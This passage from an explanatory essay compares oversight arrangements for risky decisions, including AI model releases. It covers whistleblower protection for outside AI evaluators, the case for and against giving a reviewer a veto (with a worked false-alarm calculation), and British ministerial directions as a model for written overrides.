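Enforcement under the EU AI Act has gaps too. The auditor can't make the European Commission open a case, and officials may have more urgent ones. The Act applies mainly to models on the European market, so if the agents in the separate group run on an unreleased model in California, the Commission may have no power to intervene. Illinois law is weaker, but it could apply in that case because it explicitly covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

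### Whistleblower protection for outside reviewers

The Illinois Act protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes an outside auditor. A covered employee may safely disclose a danger to state and federal authorities, to superiors, and to colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The Act doesn't list the auditor among these recipients, so an engineer who tells the auditor about the unmonitored machines would need some other protection.

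Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The employee receives monthly updates, and officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter. The Act does not give the auditor a similar right to reach the board, so in the example, an employee who agreed with the auditor could get the warning to the directors more reliably than the auditor could.

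SB 53 defines covered employees in the same way. Wilson Sonsini notes that in California they can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. AB 1405 protects whistleblowers inside an audit firm from the firm. If managers softened a report to please a client, an employee could report them, but the law would not stop the client from dismissing the firm.

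New York's general labour law protects some individual contractors as well as employees. It might therefore protect a freelance safety consultant, but it would not protect an organisation such as METR.

The EU protects outside reviewers more fully. Its Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers self-employed people and the staff of contractors who learn of a breach through their work. Cancelling a contract early can count as retaliation. A reviewer who follows the directive's reporting rules is generally not liable for revealing confidential information if she reasonably believes she must reveal it to expose a breach.

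But the directive works through each member state's own law, so an evaluator employed in San Francisco may find it hard to use. It also protects only people who report breaches of the law, so it probably won't help an evaluator who loses her contract for advising a developer to delay a risky but lawful release.

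## Should an outside reviewer be able to block a decision?

An evaluator who advises an AI developer to delay a risky but lawful release can't enforce the delay unless she has the power to block the release. US mine inspectors gained a limited form of blocking power in 1952. A manager who faces a veto can't refuse the recommendation, so he no longer weighs C against qD + W. The outcome then depends much more on whether the reviewer is right.

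### Arguments for a veto

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that private companies should not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough". They point out that other industries capable of irreversible harm must meet rigorous safety standards. Irreversibility matters here because an overruled reviewer's other options, such as publishing a finding or appealing to the board, work slowly. They may change a company's mind after a month, but OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b a month after releasing its weights.

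Delay can do lasting harm too, for example if patients die while a useful medical tool waits for approval. A veto is therefore easiest to defend when a company could reverse a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken release. Newman and colleagues also want government, academia and civil society to set and oversee the limits, which is very different from giving one evaluator a veto.

Commercial pressure is another reason to take the decision away from the company. In May 2026, the White House was considering a government review of new AI models that might not have let officials stop a release. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, because companies racing to satisfy investors would still decide whether their own products were safe. Companies do sometimes restrain themselves, as Anthropic had recently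 done by holding back its Mythos model over cybersecurity risks, but Hatheway argues that a safety system should not depend on who happens to be chief executive. Brundage and colleagues also object to companies "grading their own homework", but they propose outside audits, which can inform a decision without blocking it.

A veto would also stop companies from deciding before the review is finished. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes repeated testing and repairs before a developer decides whether to release a model. A developer with a launch date can end that process early. METR's review of Anthropic's February Risk Report came out about three months after the model did. But requiring the review to finish before the launch would also solve this problem, without letting the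 reviewer block the launch.

### Arguments against

Evaluators may object to models that are safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR it was "very difficult" to ensure that test results are good evidence of behaviour outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations were becoming less accurate as AI systems became more complex. Unreliable tests make it risky to turn one result into a binding order. They are also a reason to distrust favourable results, so they do not support simply letting companies proceed.

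It may also be unclear who is accountable for a block. Civil Service World explains that British officials cannot make the final decision on risky spending because only a minister has "the democratic mandate to take risks with public cash". Private evaluators have no such mandate. People may blame them for accidents they allowed but will rarely notice the benefits of products they stopped, which gives them a reason to object too often. Giving the veto to a public body that answers to legislators and courts would reduce this problem, though officials also fear blame for accidents.

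A company will care more about who reviews it if the reviewer can stop a launch, so a veto may lead it to look for someone lenient. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warns that firms face a serious conflict of interest when they act as both auditors and consultants. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) rules out any payment that depends on the findings. A company could meet that condition and still pick the most lenient of several honest firms. The Gujarat trial suggests that having someone other than the company choose the reviewer would be a stronger remedy.

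Finally, staff may be less candid with a reviewer who can stop their work. The METR and Redwood investigators already feared that companies might not invite evaluators back after a critical report, and companies would have more to fear from a reviewer with a veto. With a legal right of access, reviewers wouldn't need an invitation, but engineers could still keep their doubts to themselves. The American nuclear industry separates INPO's confidential reviews from the NRC's power to shut plants, but at Peach Bottom this left INPO's criticism unheeded for years.

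### How often would a veto be wrong?

Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are dangerous. She objects to 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones, which makes 40 correct objections and 95 mistaken ones. Safe decisions are so much more common that only about 30% of her objections (40 of 135) are right, even though she judges most decisions correctly.

Blocking can still pay. Let H be the average harm a block prevents when the decision is dangerous, and K the average cost of blocking a safe one. If a block always prevents the harm, the veto pays on average when

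40H > 95K, or H > 2.4K

If a mistaken block costs $1 million, the power to block is worthwhile only if the harm avoided exceeds about $2.4 million per dangerous decision. The table shows how this break-even point changes with a better reviewer or a cheaper delay.

| Arrangement | Dangerous decisions stopped | Safe decisions stopped | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer with a veto | 40 | 95 | $2.4 million |
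| She catches every dangerous decision | 50 | 95 | $1.9 million |
| She makes half as many mistaken objections | 40 | About 48 | $1.2 million |
| Short pause, then a block only if another reviewer agrees | 32 | About 10 | $0.5 million |

In this example, halving the false alarms helps more than catching every danger. Both improvements may require better access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives a method for working out what an auditor needs, and suggests that a company unwilling to give access to a model's internals could provide more data or computing power instead. But access carries risks, since people can extract training data or copy a model's abilities even through the ordinary customer interface.

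The last row assumes that each objection triggers a pause costing $50,000, and that a second reviewer with the same error rates then examines the case. If the two reviewers make mistakes independently, both object to 32 of the dangerous decisions and about ten of the safe ones. If they rely on the same faulty test, the second reviewer will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes and the benefit will largely disappear.

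Even when mistakes are independent, this arrangement lets through eight dangerous decisions that the original reviewer would have stopped alone. Once the average harm exceeds about $10 million, or ten times the cost of a mistaken block, her veto does better despite its false alarms. The case for an outright veto is therefore strongest when the harm is very large.

These figures compare a veto with having no reviewer, but a reviewer who can only advise already changes some decisions. The value of a veto therefore depends partly on whether managers can tell good objections from bad ones. Suppose they follow 24 of the 40 correct objections and only 19 of the 95 mistaken ones. A veto then affects only the 16 dangerous decisions and 76 safe ones on which they would have overruled her, and the break-even harm rises to $4.75 million. If managers instead reject advice because it is inconvenient,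 regardless of whether it is right, the figure stays at about $2.4 million.

### Pauses, second opinions and written overrides

Some arrangements let a reviewer delay a decision but not block it. The packaging plant's contract could say that a written objection from the engineer automatically stops the press for two days. That would give her time to repeat a measurement or call the insurer, and if she is wrong, the plant loses only two days of production. The manager could wait out the two days, so the pause helps only if someone acts during it. The contract should allow only one pause per finding unless she has new evidence, or she could keep the press idle indefinitely.

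The plant could use the pause to get a second opinion. The insurer or the board should choose the second engineer, because the manager could pick someone likely to agree with him. The open letter calls for AI companies to embed several evaluation organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ. A single agreed report might hide a disagreement, but readers who know that one of three evaluators objected can ask why.

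Another option is to require the organisation to reply before it goes ahead. The FAA, by contrast, can carry on as before while it prepares its answer to the NTSB. If the press had to stay idle until the manager replied, delay would cost him money. He could still send a worthless reply, or accept the advice and never act on it. The British government has a partial remedy for the second problem. When Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, makes recommendations, the government must give a target date for each one it accepts and reasons for each one it rejects. *Managing Public Money*, the rulebook of the finance ministry, HM Treasury, also requires progress reports twice a year and an immediate explanation to the committee if a date slips.

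A written override goes further by requiring a named person to sign a statement that he has read the objection and is going ahead anyway, so he can't later claim that nobody told him. Apollo advised against even internal use of the Claude Opus 4 snapshot. Under a published-override rule, an Anthropic executive would have had to either stop that use or put his name to the decision to continue.

### How British ministers overrule their officials

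British ministers already sign overrides of this kind, known as ministerial directions. The most senior civil servant in each department is normally its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. HM Treasury requires accounting officers to test significant plans against four standards:

- regularity, which covers legal powers, budgets and Treasury approval;
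- propriety, meaning high standards of public conduct and respect for Parliament's expectations;
- value for money, compared with the alternatives and with doing nothing;
- feasibility, meaning that the department can carry out the plan properly and on time.

If a plan fails one of these tests, the procedure is as follows:

1. The official tells the minister and looks for a way to change the plan so that it passes.
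2. If the minister still wants the original plan, the official must ask for a written direction and say which standard the plan fails.
3. If the minister signs the direction, the official must carry it out "without further ado".
4. The official promptly sends the papers to the Public Accounts Committee and the head of the National Audit Office, among others. The official also publishes the request and the direction unless the public interest requires confidentiality.

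According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, the official carries out the decision but the minister bears responsibility for it. A direction does not make an unlawful plan lawful. In 1991 the foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed his aid officials to help pay for the Pergau dam in Malaysia, although their accounting officer had objected that it was a bad use of aid. The High Court ruled in 1994 that the aid was unlawful. Britain still paid, using money from outside the aid budget.

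Ministers have seldom issued directions in ordinary times. Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, lists 26 from 1990 to July 2000, with no more than five in any year. The government's collection, *Ministerial Directions*, has none from 2011 to 2014. The number rose from five in 2019 to 19 in 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*. Most of the 2020 directions concerned support for businesses during the pandemic. Officials could not show that emergency loans and grants were good value, but ministers may still have been right to provide them.

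The low numbers could mean that the procedure works, or that officials are reluctant to object. Durrant, in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, writes that ministers who receive such a warning normally choose another option. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* (2016) accepted that the threat of a direction can prevent bad decisions, but said nobody could know how systematically this happened. It concluded that officials were not using the power effectively, partly because they thought standing up to a minister would damage their careers. A vast computer programme for the National Health Service ran from 2002 to 2011 without a direction, despite clear concerns about its value. Brecknell (2016), in *Publish accounting officers’ concerns on risky policies, say MPs*, reports that MPs made the same complaint about the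 Home Office's e-borders programme.

The National Audit Office recommended that accounting officers approve major projects more explicitly at set stages. The Treasury's rules now require a written assessment when a project enters the government's portfolio of major projects or departs from its agreed plan, and they normally require a summary to be published. The accounting officer therefore has to record a judgement even if she would rather avoid an argument.

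In Northern Ireland, the finance minister or the whole Executive, its devolved government, must also approve a direction. Ministers there still issued 69 between January 2020 and October 2022, covering about £1.9 billion, while England had 26 and Scotland and Wales had none. Of the 69, 51 related to the pandemic. The Northern Ireland Audit Office noted that asking for a direction can be a sign of strength in an official, or a way to pass responsibility to the minister. It could not explain why Northern Ireland had so many. The Assembly's Public Accounts Committee had not scrutinised the latest 14 because it stopped sitting after the Executive collapsed.

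The public record may also be incomplete. In March 2026, a Treasury minister declined to say whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026). MPs on the relevant committees should still receive copies of any such directions in confidence.

### Where the comparison with safety review fails

An accounting officer runs the department, so she can see its papers without asking for access. Unlike an outside reviewer, she also depends on ministers for her career. The minister needs her to release the money, whereas an AI developer can release a model without its evaluator's help. For a written override to work with an AI developer, a law or contract would have to prevent the model's release until the override was signed.

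A minister who signs a direction may have to defend it before a committee of MPs, and eventually to voters, whereas a company executive may answer only to directors who wanted the launch as much as he did. The executive could also call the objection confidential, so the rule would need to specify who outside the company receives it.

Most ministerial directions concern money, and MPs can question a minister about a wasteful grant after the department has paid it. Questioning the minister afterwards is far less useful when the mistake kills people. Requiring a written override also deters only people who fear being blamed. It probably wouldn't have deterred Stockton Rush from diving in the Titan submersible, because he would have been willing to sign one before every dive.
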